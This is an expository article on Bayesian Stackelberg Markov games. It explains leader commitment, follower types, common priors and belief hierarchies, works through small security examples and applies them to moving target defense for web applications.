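# Bayesian Stackelberg Markov games: planning against several possible opponents without reasoning about beliefs about beliefs

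## The model: a leader, a follower of unknown type, and a changing state

A Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game (BSMG) is a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Two players, a leader and a follower, interact over many steps. The leader fixes a plan in advance, and the follower learns that plan and chooses its best reply. The leader knows how likely each of several types of follower is, but not which type it faces. The situation changes from step to step, partly because of what the players do. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) proposed the model in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* for the defense of computer systems, where an operator has to put a system online before anyone can attack it.

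The name combines three older ideas: "Stackelberg" refers to the leader's advance commitment, "Bayesian" to the probabilities over follower types, and "Markov game" to the changing state.

### Commitment

In the standard example of a Stackelberg game, two firms choose how much to produce. A firm that can commit to a quantity before its rival decides may earn considerably more than if both chose simultaneously. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that this requires a commitment the leader cannot go back on and the follower sees before moving. The same structure underlies other work in economics, including the theory of contract design, as *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes.

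Conitzer uses a small game to show the value of commitment. The leader picks Up or Down, and the follower picks Left or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each player gets 1. If the leader instead binds itself to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without being bound to it would achieve nothing, because the follower would expect the leader to switch back to Up to gain 1 more.

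The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. For example, a guard might toss a coin each night to decide which door to watch. Suppose the leader commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower then expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it plays Right. The leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. The follower knows these probabilities but does not see which action the leader has drawn before choosing its own. If it did, the leader would in effect be committing to either Up or Down, and could never get more than 2.

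As the odds approach even, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5. At even odds the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, so the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie. Game theorists usually assume it does so in the leader's favour. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment under that assumption, together with the follower's reply. At this equilibrium in Conitzer's game, the leader mixes evenly, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 2.5.

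Assuming that an attacker breaks ties in the leader's favor may look odd, but it does little harm. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, the leader can generally shift its probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants. The tie-breaking rule ensures that a best commitment exists, rather than a series of ever better ones. Korzhyk and colleagues also compare the result with a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. A leader never does worse in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium than in a Nash equilibrium of the same game, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy.

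Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have both scheduled patrols with software that assumes the follower, here an attacker, knows the leader's plan. The reasoning is that an attacker can watch patrols for weeks before acting, but undercover officers are hard to watch, and some attackers may not try. Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games, in which a defender spreads limited resources over targets. They showed that if a defender able to cover a group of targets can also choose to cover only some of them, any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so it remains a sound choice even if the attacker has not observed the defender's plan. The result no longer holds when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and they did not consider a defender who is unsure which kind of attacker it faces.

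### Types and priors

To predict a follower's reply, the leader needs to know what the follower wants, and a security planner rarely knows this exactly. Game theorists handle this problem by listing the possible kinds of follower, called types, each with its own actions and payoffs. Only the follower knows its own type. Sengupta and Kambhampati's poster for their project *Learning Movement Policies in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) contrasts "script kiddie vs. nation state", where a script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools.

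The leader also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the types before play. A shop guard might think that seven thieves in ten want cash and the other three want jewellery. These probabilities can come from the leader's own judgement or from watching a population of past followers, as *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out.

Put commitment and types together, with a single round of play, and the result is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, illustrate it with a security robot that patrols a region and may meet any of several types of robber. The robber studies the pattern of patrols and then decides where to strike. Write $x$ for the leader's mixed strategy, $\theta(i)$ for the prior probability of type $i$, and $q_i(x)$ for that type's best reply to $x$. The leader then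 solves

$$\max_x \; \sum_i \theta(i)\, U^{\mathcal D}\big(x, q_i(x)\big),$$

where $U^{\mathcal D}$ is the leader's expected payoff against the type in question. Each type looks after itself and replies to $x$ without regard to the other types. The leader has no such freedom. It must choose one $x$ for all of them, and a patrol that deters one kind of robber may leave the door open to another.

The game has only one follower, however many types there are. Researchers also study games with several followers at once, which are a different and larger problem.

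### States, discounting and stationary policies

A Bayesian Stackelberg game ends after one round, but many contests last for several, and the outcome of one round often determines how the next one starts. For example, an intruder who takes over one machine on a network starts the next round from a stronger position.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the standard model of such contests, the stochastic game, now also known as a Markov game. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step the game is in one of a set of states, and the players choose their actions. The current state and those actions determine what each player receives and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier.

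Since play may go on forever, the players need a way to add up payoffs that stretch into the future. The usual method is to multiply each payoff by a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a payoff of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 6.4 today. The value of a state $s$ to a player is the expected discounted total from that state onward:

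$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff at step $t$ and $s_0$ is the starting state.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions throughout the game. It can depend on everything that has happened so far, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state. For example, an operator follows a stationary policy if they switch databases with probability 0.3 whenever the system is running MySQL, regardless of what happened earlier. Shapley proved that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

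Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that even the number of deterministic stationary policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A player with four actions in each of four states has 256 deterministic policies. Deng and colleagues also note that in the simplest case, with one state and a discount factor of zero, a Markov game is an ordinary one-shot game.

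### Why computer defenders wanted both types and states

The practical need for this model came from moving target defense. Operators of a web application cannot find and fix every flaw in it, and attackers have time to study it before they attack. In moving target defense, the operator keeps switching the system between configurations, for example between the programming languages Python and PHP or the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, so that what an attacker has learned may no longer apply. Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, were the first to treat the choice of switches as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The operator is the leader because it deploys a switching policy that hackers then study, and the follower types represent the operator's uncertainty about the hackers. But the cost of a switch depends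 on both the current configuration and the next one, and a one-shot game has no current configuration. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, took switching costs into account, but their solution still used the same probabilities in every configuration. Markov games could represent the current configuration, but those used for security assumed a single known type of attacker, an attacker who knew nothing about the defender's policy, or both.

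Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, had already studied how a leader should commit in a Markov game. Sengupta and Kambhampati added uncertainty about the follower, expressed as a prior for every state.

### The formal definition

Sengupta and Kambhampati define a BSMG as a list of eight items, $(P, S, \Theta, A, \tau, U, \gamma^{\mathcal D}, \gamma^{\mathcal A})$. The right-hand column of the table shows what each item stands for in their model of a web application.

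| Item | Meaning | In the web application |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | The players: one leader, and one follower who may be any of $t$ types | The operator; a database hacker, a script kiddie or a mainstream hacker |
| $S$ | A finite set of states | The four pairings of language and database |
| $\Theta$ | For each state $s$, a prior $\theta_s$ over the follower types | The same prior in all four states |
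| $A$ | The actions open to the leader and to each type in each state | Switch to any configuration or stay; exploit a known flaw |
| $\tau$ | The probability of each next state, given the current state, the follower's type and both actions | The system moves to the configuration the operator chose |
| $U$ | The payoffs to the leader and to each type, given the state and both actions | Damage from the attack, and for the operator also the cost of switching |
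| $\gamma^{\mathcal D}, \gamma^{\mathcal A}$ | The discount factors of leader and follower | The same for both |

The payoffs need not be exact opposites. In the 2016 model of Vadlamudi and colleagues, an attack on MySQL gives the operator a payoff of −2 and the hacker 6 if the system is running MySQL and Python. If the system has moved to PostgreSQL and Python, the same attack gives the operator 5 and the hacker −8.

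Only the follower has types; the leader has no private information about itself. Every type of follower knows the leader's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, but not which action the leader will draw. Sengupta and Kambhampati call this deliberately pessimistic assumption a strong threat model. Because the follower knows the policy and the game specifies the prior over follower types, neither player has to reason about the other's beliefs about beliefs.

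In Sengupta and Kambhampati's simulation of the game, each step starts in a state $s$. The simulation draws a follower type according to $\theta_s$. The leader draws an action from its policy for that state, and the follower takes the action its type prefers. Both receive their payoffs, and $\tau$ gives the probability of each possible next state.

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium carries over from the one-shot game. It now consists of a stationary policy $x$ for the leader and a best-response policy $q_i$ for each follower type, with ties again broken in the leader's favor. Followers don't need to randomize, because once $x$ is fixed, each type faces a Markov decision process, a planning problem with a single decision-maker, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

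A BSMG generalizes two earlier models. With one state and no weight on future rewards, it is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. With one follower type, it is a Markov game with a leader, of the kind Letchford and colleagues studied.

Two of the requirements are demanding. First, Sengupta and Kambhampati assume that leader and follower discount the future at the same rate, which rules out an attacker who is more impatient than the defender. Second, someone has to supply payoffs for every type, or at least a simulator that generates them. *Adaptive moving target defense in web applications and networks using factored MDP* (2025) presents an alternative with no predefined attacker payoffs, in which the defender incorporates the attacker's responses into its own decision process as they occur.

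### The two-target example

A much smaller game shows how the pieces interact. A leader has one guard and two targets, A and B. It commits to covering A with probability $p$ and otherwise covers B. The follower knows $p$ but not where the guard is, and attacks one target. The follower is one of two types, and the leader assigns probability $\theta$ to type 1 and $1-\theta$ to type 2.

| Attack on | Leader | Type 1 | Type 2 |
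|---|---|---|---|
| a covered target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, uncovered | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| B, uncovered | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The game has one state and lasts one step, so it is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. It is also a security game as Korzhyk and colleagues define it, because covering a target always helps the defender and hurts whoever attacks it. The leader cares more about A. Type 1 also prefers A, while type 2 prefers B.

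If the leader splits its guarding evenly, for example, then $p = 1/2$. Type 1 expects 1.5 from attacking A and 0.5 from attacking B, so it attacks A, and the leader loses 2 on average. Type 2 expects 0.5 from A and 1 from B, so it attacks B, and the leader loses 1 on average. Averaged over the types, the leader's expected payoff is $-2\theta - (1-\theta)$, or $-(1+\theta)$. Guarding A slightly more often would reduce the loss to type 1 and increase the loss to type 2.

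## Why a committed leader needs no beliefs about beliefs

The leader in the two-target example needed only one belief to predict the attacks, the probability $\theta$ that the attacker is type 1. The attackers needed no beliefs about the leader, because they knew $p$. An attacker who did not know $p$ would have to guess where the guard is likely to be. The guard's likely position depends on which type the leader expects, so the attacker would need a belief about the leader's belief. The leader would then need a belief about the attacker's belief, and so on without end. Game theorists call this sequence a belief hierarchy.

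### The hierarchy, level by level

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with games whose players lack information about each other. Suppose two players don't know each other's payoffs. Player 1's first-order belief is a probability distribution over player 2's possible payoffs. Its second-order belief is a distribution over player 2's possible first-order beliefs, and its third-order belief is a distribution over player 2's possible second-order beliefs. In principle every level matters, because player 1's best action depends on what player 2 will do, and player 2 reasons in the same way. The number of beliefs at each level also grows with the number of players, so in a five-player game each player has to form four first-order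 beliefs and sixteen second-order ones.

In the two-target example, the first three levels might look like this:

- **First order:** The leader thinks the attacker is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2.
- **Second order:** The attacker thinks the leader probably puts 0.5 on type 1, but may put 0.8 on it.
- **Third order:** The leader thinks the attacker is probably torn between 0.5 and 0.8, but may be certain of 0.5.

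The first of these beliefs is a single number, the second is a probability distribution over such numbers, and the third is a distribution over those distributions. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, set out the construction formally. Let $S$ be the set of facts that $n$ players may be unsure about, and let $\Pi(X)$ stand for the set of all probability distributions over a set $X$. Then

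$$X_0 = S, \qquad T_k = \Pi(X_{k-1}), \qquad X_k = X_{k-1} \times (T_k)^n ,$$

where $T_k$ contains the possible beliefs of order $k$, and $X_k$ describes the facts together with everyone's beliefs up to that order. Mertens and Zamir also required the levels to fit together. A player's beliefs at one level must agree with its beliefs at the levels below, and each player must be certain of its own beliefs. Even if $S$ has only two members, $T_1$ is already infinite.

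### How a common prior replaces the hierarchy

Harsanyi solved this by putting everything a player knows privately, including its beliefs, into its type. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own. A firm's type consists of its costs, financial resources and information about the other firm. Harsanyi treated the two types as drawn by lottery before play. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the odds. The firms are then much like card players, who know what is in the deck but not in each other's hands, and the ordinary methods of game theory apply.

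Game theorists now call the odds of this lottery a common prior. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, players have a common prior $\pi$ if the belief of every type $t_i$ equals $\pi(\cdot \mid t_i)$, the probabilities $\pi$ gives everything else once player $i$ knows its own type.

This single distribution generates every level of the hierarchy. Suppose the leader in the two-target example sometimes receives a tip that a type 1 attacker is in the area, and that both players know these probabilities:

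| | Type 1 attacker | Type 2 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader has a tip** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Leader has no tip** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A leader with a tip believes that the attacker is type 1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A leader without a tip believes this with probability 0.2. A type 1 attacker believes with probability 0.8 that the leader has a tip. Its second-order belief therefore assigns probability 0.8 to a leader who is 80% sure of facing type 1, and 0.2 to a leader who is 20% sure. A leader with a tip believes with probability 0.8 that the attacker holds this second-order belief, and that is part of the leader's third-order belief. Higher-order beliefs can be computed from the same four numbers, but solving the game doesn't require computing them.

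The original example, without tips, is even simpler. The leader has no private information, so the attacker knows that the leader's belief is $\theta$, the leader knows that the attacker knows this, and so on. Every belief above the first level is therefore certain. The same is true in any BSMG whose prior both players know, because only the follower has types.

It might seem that a type must leave out some of what the full hierarchy contains. Mertens and Zamir proved that it need not. They constructed a set $T$, the universal type space, that satisfies

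$$T = \Pi\big(S \times T^{\,n-1}\big).$$

A type is a probability distribution over the facts and the types of the other $n-1$ players. Mertens and Zamir showed that a set of such types exists, even though the definition looks circular, and that it includes a type for every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. The set is enormous, and applied models use a handful of types instead. Mertens and Zamir justified this by showing that a model with finitely many states can approximate the beliefs in any such game as closely as one likes. But players whose beliefs are close may still behave differently.

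A common prior is a stronger assumption than types alone. Types can represent any coherent hierarchy of beliefs, but only some hierarchies, which Mertens and Zamir call consistent, could have come from a single lottery whose odds everyone knows.

The infinite levels of belief are still present, but the modeller assumes them all at once and no player calculates them. Battigalli (2023) tells students in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* that theorists informally assume the Bayesian game itself is common knowledge. This means that the description of the game is true, everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

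### Does Bayesian Nash equilibrium require infinite reasoning?

The standard solution for a game with types and no commitment is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player plays a best response to the others' strategies, given its beliefs. When Sengupta and Kambhampati compare the BSMG with earlier models, they write that this equilibrium requires "infinite reasoning capabilities", citing work by the economist Willemien Kets.

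Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, claims that the standard framework treats players *as if* they could form a belief about every event at every level of the hierarchy. This assumption concerns which beliefs players can hold and has little to do with how much work it takes to find an equilibrium. Kets also notes that if the game has finitely many types, a type's beliefs up to some finite order determine all its higher-order beliefs.

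The assumption can affect which equilibria a model has. Kets proved that no standard model can represent, in every game, players who reason to a limited depth, because in some games the model will have equilibria that such players could not reach. Other researchers have therefore built models with finite levels of belief. But "infinite reasoning" overstates what players must calculate. Without commitment, they must know the prior and each other's payoffs, and find strategies that are best replies to one another. The two-target example shows how much this requires.

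### The two-target example, with and without commitment

Let $\theta = 1/2$, so the two types are equally likely. Type 1 expects $3(1-p)$ from attacking A and $p$ from attacking B, so it attacks A when $p \le 3/4$. Type 2 expects $1-p$ from A and $2p$ from B, so it attacks B when $p \ge 1/3$.

First suppose the leader commits to $p$ and the attacker knows it. If $p$ is below 1/3, both types attack A and the leader loses more than 2.66 on average. If $p$ is above 3/4, both attack B and the leader loses more than 1.5. In between, type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B, and the leader expects

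$$\tfrac12 \cdot (-4)(1-p) + \tfrac12 \cdot (-2)\,p = p - 2 .$$

This rises with $p$, so the best commitment is $p = 3/4$, which is worth −1.25.

Now suppose that leader and attacker choose at the same time. In equilibrium the leader can't always guard A, because both types would then attack B and it would want to guard B instead. It can't always guard B either, for the corresponding reason. It therefore has to randomize, which it will do only if guarding A and guarding B give the same expected loss. Let $a$ be the overall probability of an attack on A. The leader's expected loss is $2(1-a)$ if it guards A and $4a$ if it guards B, so $a$ must be $1/3$.

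Averaged over the two attacker types, the probability of an attack on A must be 1/3. With $\theta = 1/2$, this requires type 2 always to attack B and type 1 to attack A with probability $1/(3\theta) = 2/3$. (If $\theta$ were below 1/3, type 2 would have to randomize instead.) Type 1 randomizes only if it is indifferent between the targets, which again means $p = 3/4$. The leader's expected payoff is $-4 \times 1/3$, or about −1.33.

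| | Attacker knows $p$ | Simultaneous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guarding A | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Type 1 | Attacks A | Attacks A with probability 2/3 |
| Type 2 | Attacks B | Attacks B |
| Leader's expected payoff | −1.25 | −1.33 |
| What the attacker must know | Its own payoffs and $p$ | Its own payoffs, the leader's payoffs and $\theta$ |

The leader guards the targets the same way in both games, and only type 1 behaves differently. If type 1 always attacked A in the simultaneous game, half of all attacks would fall on A and the leader would do better to guard A all the time. When type 1 sends a third of its attacks to B, the leader no longer gains by doing so.

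To get this right, type 1 has to know the leader's prior. If the leader's $\theta$ is 0.5 but type 1 thinks it is 0.8, type 1 attacks A with probability 0.42. A leader who foresaw this mistake would always guard B, losing 0.83 on average instead of the 1.58 it would lose by guarding A. A type 1 attacker who foresaw that response would always attack A. Second- and third-order beliefs therefore matter even though the game has only two types and one step.

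None of this arises when the attacker knows $p$. As Korzhyk and colleagues point out, an attacker who has seen the defender's mixed strategy can reply to it without knowing the defender's payoffs. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's prior either. The one small exception is at $p = 3/4$, where type 1 is indifferent and would have to know what the leader prefers to break the tie in the leader's favor. The leader can avoid this by guarding A with probability 0.74. Type 1 then strictly prefers A, and the leader gets −1.26.

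Commitment also makes the problem easier to set up. The leader can go through the possible values of $p$, work out each type's reply and pick the value that gives it the best result. In the simultaneous game, each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Some games also have several equilibria, and, as Letchford and colleagues note, players who choose strategies from different equilibria may end up in none. Commitment avoids these problems and never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would. For finite two-player games, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that the leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player.

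Sengupta and Kambhampati say that specifying the prior in advance lets them avoid reasoning about nested beliefs. But the simultaneous game in the two-target example also has a specified prior, and the attacker still has to know it. The BSMG relies on four assumptions: the leader has no private information, the follower sees the policy, someone supplies the prior, and the type is redrawn at every step. Dropping them one at a time shows what each contributes.

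### If the leader has private information

The leader who sometimes gets a tip can commit in advance to a policy of guarding A with probability 0.9 if it has a tip and 0.5 if it doesn't. The attacker knows both probabilities but not whether the leader has had a tip.

Type 1 attacks A whenever it expects A to be guarded with probability below 0.75. It knows that tips are more common when the attacker is type 1, so it believes with probability 0.8 that the leader has a tip. It therefore expects A to be guarded with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and it attacks B. If it had used the leader's overall rate of guarding A, which is 0.7, it would have attacked A.

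So the attacker needs a first-order belief about what the leader knows, and needs the common prior to form it, but still does not need the leader's payoffs. More of the belief hierarchy returns if the leader commits only after learning whether there is a tip, because the policy may then reveal the tip. The attacker has to consider which policy a leader would choose with a tip and which without one. A leader who expects this will choose its policy partly for what the attacker will infer from it.

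### If the follower cannot see the policy

The simultaneous game is the extreme case, in which the follower learns nothing about the policy and has to deduce it. In practice, an attacker may learn more than the policy, or may get incomplete or wrong information about it.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models an attacker whose reconnaissance reveals the defender's complete sensor configuration, whereas a BSMG attacker would know only the probabilities. An attacker who sees the configuration needs no beliefs at all, but the defender loses the benefit of randomizing. In the two-target example, a leader whose guard was visible would post it at A, both types would attack B, and the leader would get −2 instead of −1.25.

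*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares three attackers who differ in what they know. Each faces a defender on an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder can take through a network. The defender places detectors on a fixed number of nodes, and the attacker chooses a route. The attacker's payoff is its probability of reaching a target before the defender next intervenes, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that probability.

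- **The informed attacker** knows where the detectors are and plans around them.
- **The blind attacker** knows only how many detectors there are and assumes that every placement is equally likely.
- **The belief-based attacker** has its own estimate of how likely it is to be caught at each node, which may be wrong and which the defender cannot see.

Against the informed attacker, the defender has no beliefs to reason about. Against the blind attacker, it has to know that the attacker is blind, and it can then work out the attacker's route and put detectors on it. Against the belief-based attacker, it needs a probability distribution over what the attacker might believe. Kouam and Rass call this a second-order belief, and it brings back one level of the hierarchy. The hierarchy stops there because their attacker acts on its beliefs without considering whether the defender might have wanted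 it to hold them.

To obtain the defender's distribution, Kouam and Rass suppose that the defender plants misleading clues during the attacker's reconnaissance and knows what range of beliefs these will produce. The defender then draws many sample beliefs from that range, works out the attacker's best route for each, and chooses the placement that gives the attacker the lowest average chance of success. By the paper's error bound, about 740 samples are enough to estimate the average for any one placement to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

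They illustrate the benefit with a network of six nodes and a single detector. Two short routes, through B and through C, each succeed with probability 0.80 if the attacker avoids detection, and a longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. An informed attacker always finds a short route open, so it succeeds with probability 0.80. Suppose instead that the attacker thinks B is slightly more likely to be guarded than C. It will go through C, and a defender who knows this can guard C and stop the attack completely. (Kouam and Rass have the attacker going through B here, which contradicts their own formula, but the argument works with the letters swapped.)

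The comparison makes an informed attacker look more dangerous than it would be in a BSMG. Kouam and Rass's defender never randomizes, because they think network operators want clear instructions. If the defender instead tossed a coin to choose between guarding B and guarding C, and the attacker knew this but not the result, each short route would succeed with probability 0.40. The longer route would still succeed with probability 0.35. An attacker that knew only the policy would therefore succeed half as often as one that could see where the detector was.

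Kouam and Rass also tested their methods on attack graphs of three systems. On the graph of the MiR100, an industrial robot, the best placement was the same against all three attackers. Most routes in that graph pass through a few bottlenecks, so the attacker usually has one best move whatever it believes. On the graph of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with four largely separate lines of attack, the best placements differed. The placement designed for an informed attacker did worse against belief-based attackers than the one designed for them.

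Kouam and Rass prove that if a defender prepares for an informed attacker, an attacker acting on any other belief can do no better against the defender's placement than the informed one. The defender may do better by planning for the attacker's actual beliefs, but only if its distribution over those beliefs is right. Their proof also requires the two sides to have opposite payoffs. In the two-target example they don't, and a misinformed attacker can be worse for the leader than an informed one. Suppose the leader guards A with probability 75%, but type 1 thinks it is 80%. Type 1 then attacks B instead of A, and the leader's expected payoff falls from −1.25 to −1.5.

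A leader may also not know whether it is being watched. Korzhyk and colleagues propose modelling this doubt as part of the game. In the two-target example, the leader should choose $p = 3/4$ whether or not the attacker has seen the policy. If half of all attackers have seen it, the leader gets about −1.29. But the doubt does matter in Conitzer's game from the previous section, where the leader should mix evenly if the follower knows its policy and always play Up if not. Even in the two-target example, the attackers who have not seen the policy still need to know $\theta$.

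### If nobody supplies the prior

*Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) points out that early methods for computing the best commitment took the prior as known. The leader will often be unsure of the prior, but in a one-step game with commitment, this uncertainty does not require higher-order beliefs. The attackers' replies depend on $p$ and not on $\theta$, so for any given $p$ the leader's expected payoff is a weighted average over the types. A leader who thinks $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 can therefore use 0.5.

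For the same reason, the players don't need a common prior. The attacker may disagree with the leader's $\theta$, or have no opinion about it, and will still attack the same target. The leader may still choose a poor policy because its estimate of $\theta$ is bad, but the error is only in its first-level belief.

Without commitment, disagreement about the prior is much more serious, as the attacker who mistook 0.5 for 0.8 showed. The players can no longer infer each other's beliefs from a single shared distribution, so each needs a belief about the other's prior and a belief about the other's belief about its own. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that such games can still have equilibria under certain technical conditions, for types that can carry infinite hierarchies of beliefs.

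A leader might also learn the prior from experience. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), the defender starts with a belief about the attacker's profile and updates it during the game. Sengupta and Kambhampati recommend something similar for a defender who can interact with a real adversary, although they think it is nearly impossible to get enough of this interaction in computer security. An attacker who knows that its actions will change the leader's belief may have a reason to act differently.

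### If the type persists

Whether the leader needs beliefs about beliefs depends on how long each attacker stays. If a new attacker is drawn at each step and the leader already knows the odds of each type, the leader learns nothing from one attack about who will attack next. If the same attacker stays throughout, the leader can learn its type from what it does, and the attacker may try to pass for another type. To judge whether the disguise is worthwhile, the attacker needs a second-order belief, about what the leader believes now and how the leader will revise that belief. A leader who suspects a disguise then needs a third-order belief.

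Commitment can still prevent this. A stationary policy does not respond to past attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising itself. A leader that does want to respond can commit to a rule that fixes its response to every possible history, and the attacker can then plan against that rule without considering what the leader believes. The nested beliefs return when the leader learns about the attacker and changes its policy without having committed in advance to a rule for doing so.

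When a game lasts several steps and the type is redrawn at each one, Sengupta and Kambhampati have each type plan as though it will be the attacker at every later step. An attacker that expected other types to take its place would need to know the prior probability of each type, even though it can see the leader's full policy, because the other types' actions would help determine later states.

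## Checking whether the opponent keeps its type

A shop may lose stock to twelve different thieves in a year, or to one thief who comes back every month. With twelve thieves, the opponent's type is redrawn at random at every step, while a single returning thief has a persistent type, drawn at random once. A modeller has to decide which case applies before solving a BSMG, because the 2020 paper that introduced the model mixes the two.

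### What the 2020 paper assumes

Sengupta and Kambhampati's learning algorithm draws a new follower (attacker) type at every step and averages the leader's value for the next state over all the types. The convergence proof relies on that average. The leader therefore plans as if the attacker's type could change at every step.

The followers' values work differently. When type $i$ acts, the algorithm updates that type's values towards

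$$r^{i} + \gamma V^{i}(s'),$$

where $r^i$ is the payoff type $i$ has just received and $V^i(s')$ is what type $i$ itself expects to earn from the next state onward. In other words, each type counts on being the attacker at every later step. The Markov decision process that each type faces in Sengupta and Kambhampati's proof rests on the same assumption, because no other type ever appears in it.

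The mismatch does no harm if transitions are leader-controlled, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the leader's action. An attacker then can't affect the next state, so it chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, whichever type the leader faces next. If the prior is also the same in every state, any stationary policy has the same expected value for the leader whether or not the type persists. The web application from the first section meets both conditions. In a second version of that experiment, switches with a high switching cost sometimes fail and leave the system in its current state, but the attacker still doesn't affect the transitions.

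Sengupta and Kambhampati's other experiment, on placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network, does let the attacker change the state. But it has only one type of attacker, so redrawing the type changes nothing. Neither experiment covers a case where the two assumptions give different answers.

For example, suppose an attacker can either steal data worth 1 now or plant a back door that lets the next attacker steal data worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, an attacker who is sure to return values the back door at 1.6 and plants it. If the next attacker has only an even chance of being the same type, the back door is worth 0.8 to the current attacker, who steals the data instead. A BSMG predicts that the attacker will plant the back door in both cases.

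If the type does persist, the BSMG gets the followers' replies right but may get the leader's calculation wrong. Suppose only a skilled type of attacker plants back doors. A leader that finds one should be certain it is facing the skilled type, but a BSMG with the same prior in every state still uses the original odds. The modeller could raise the skilled type's probability in that state, but the right probability depends on which types reach the state, and that depends on the leader's policy.

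### What can go wrong when the leader learns

As the last section mentioned, Sengupta and Kambhampati advise a defender who can observe a real attacker to update the prior. The standard method is Bayes' rule. If the leader gives type $i$ probability $b(i)$ and then sees action $a$, its new probability is

$$b'(i) = \frac{q_i(a)\, b(i)}{\sum_j q_j(a)\, b(j)},$$

where $q_i(a)$ is the probability that type $i$ takes action $a$. If the types are redrawn and the leader knows the odds, this tells it nothing about the next attacker. (If it doesn't know the odds it can learn them, which is the problem that *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* addresses.) If the type persists, updating looks like an obvious improvement. But the formula needs $q_i(a)$, so the leader has to assume something about how each type behaves, and an attacker who knows this can make the assumption false.

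The two-target example shows how. The single state, the discount factor of 0.8 and the even odds are unchanged, but the same attacker now stays for the whole game. The leader guards A with probability $p = 3/4$ at the first step. It expects type 1 to attack A and type 2 to attack B, so it takes the first attack as proof of the attacker's type. From then on it plays the best commitment against that type alone. Against type 1 this is still $p = 3/4$, which limits the leader's loss to 1 a step. Against type 2 it is $p = 1/3$, the lowest value at which type 2 still attacks B, and the loss is 0.67 a step. If the attackers behaved as expected, the leader would get −1.25 on average at the first step and −0.83 at each later one.

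An attacker who knows this rule can choose which policy to face. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later steps together count four times as much as the first, because $0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 4$. The attacker's sums are as follows.

| | First step | Each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 attacks A first** | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 3.75 |
| **Type 1 attacks B first** | 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 8.75 |
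| **Type 2 attacks B first** | 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 4.17 |
| **Type 2 attacks A first** | 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 | 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 | 6.25 |

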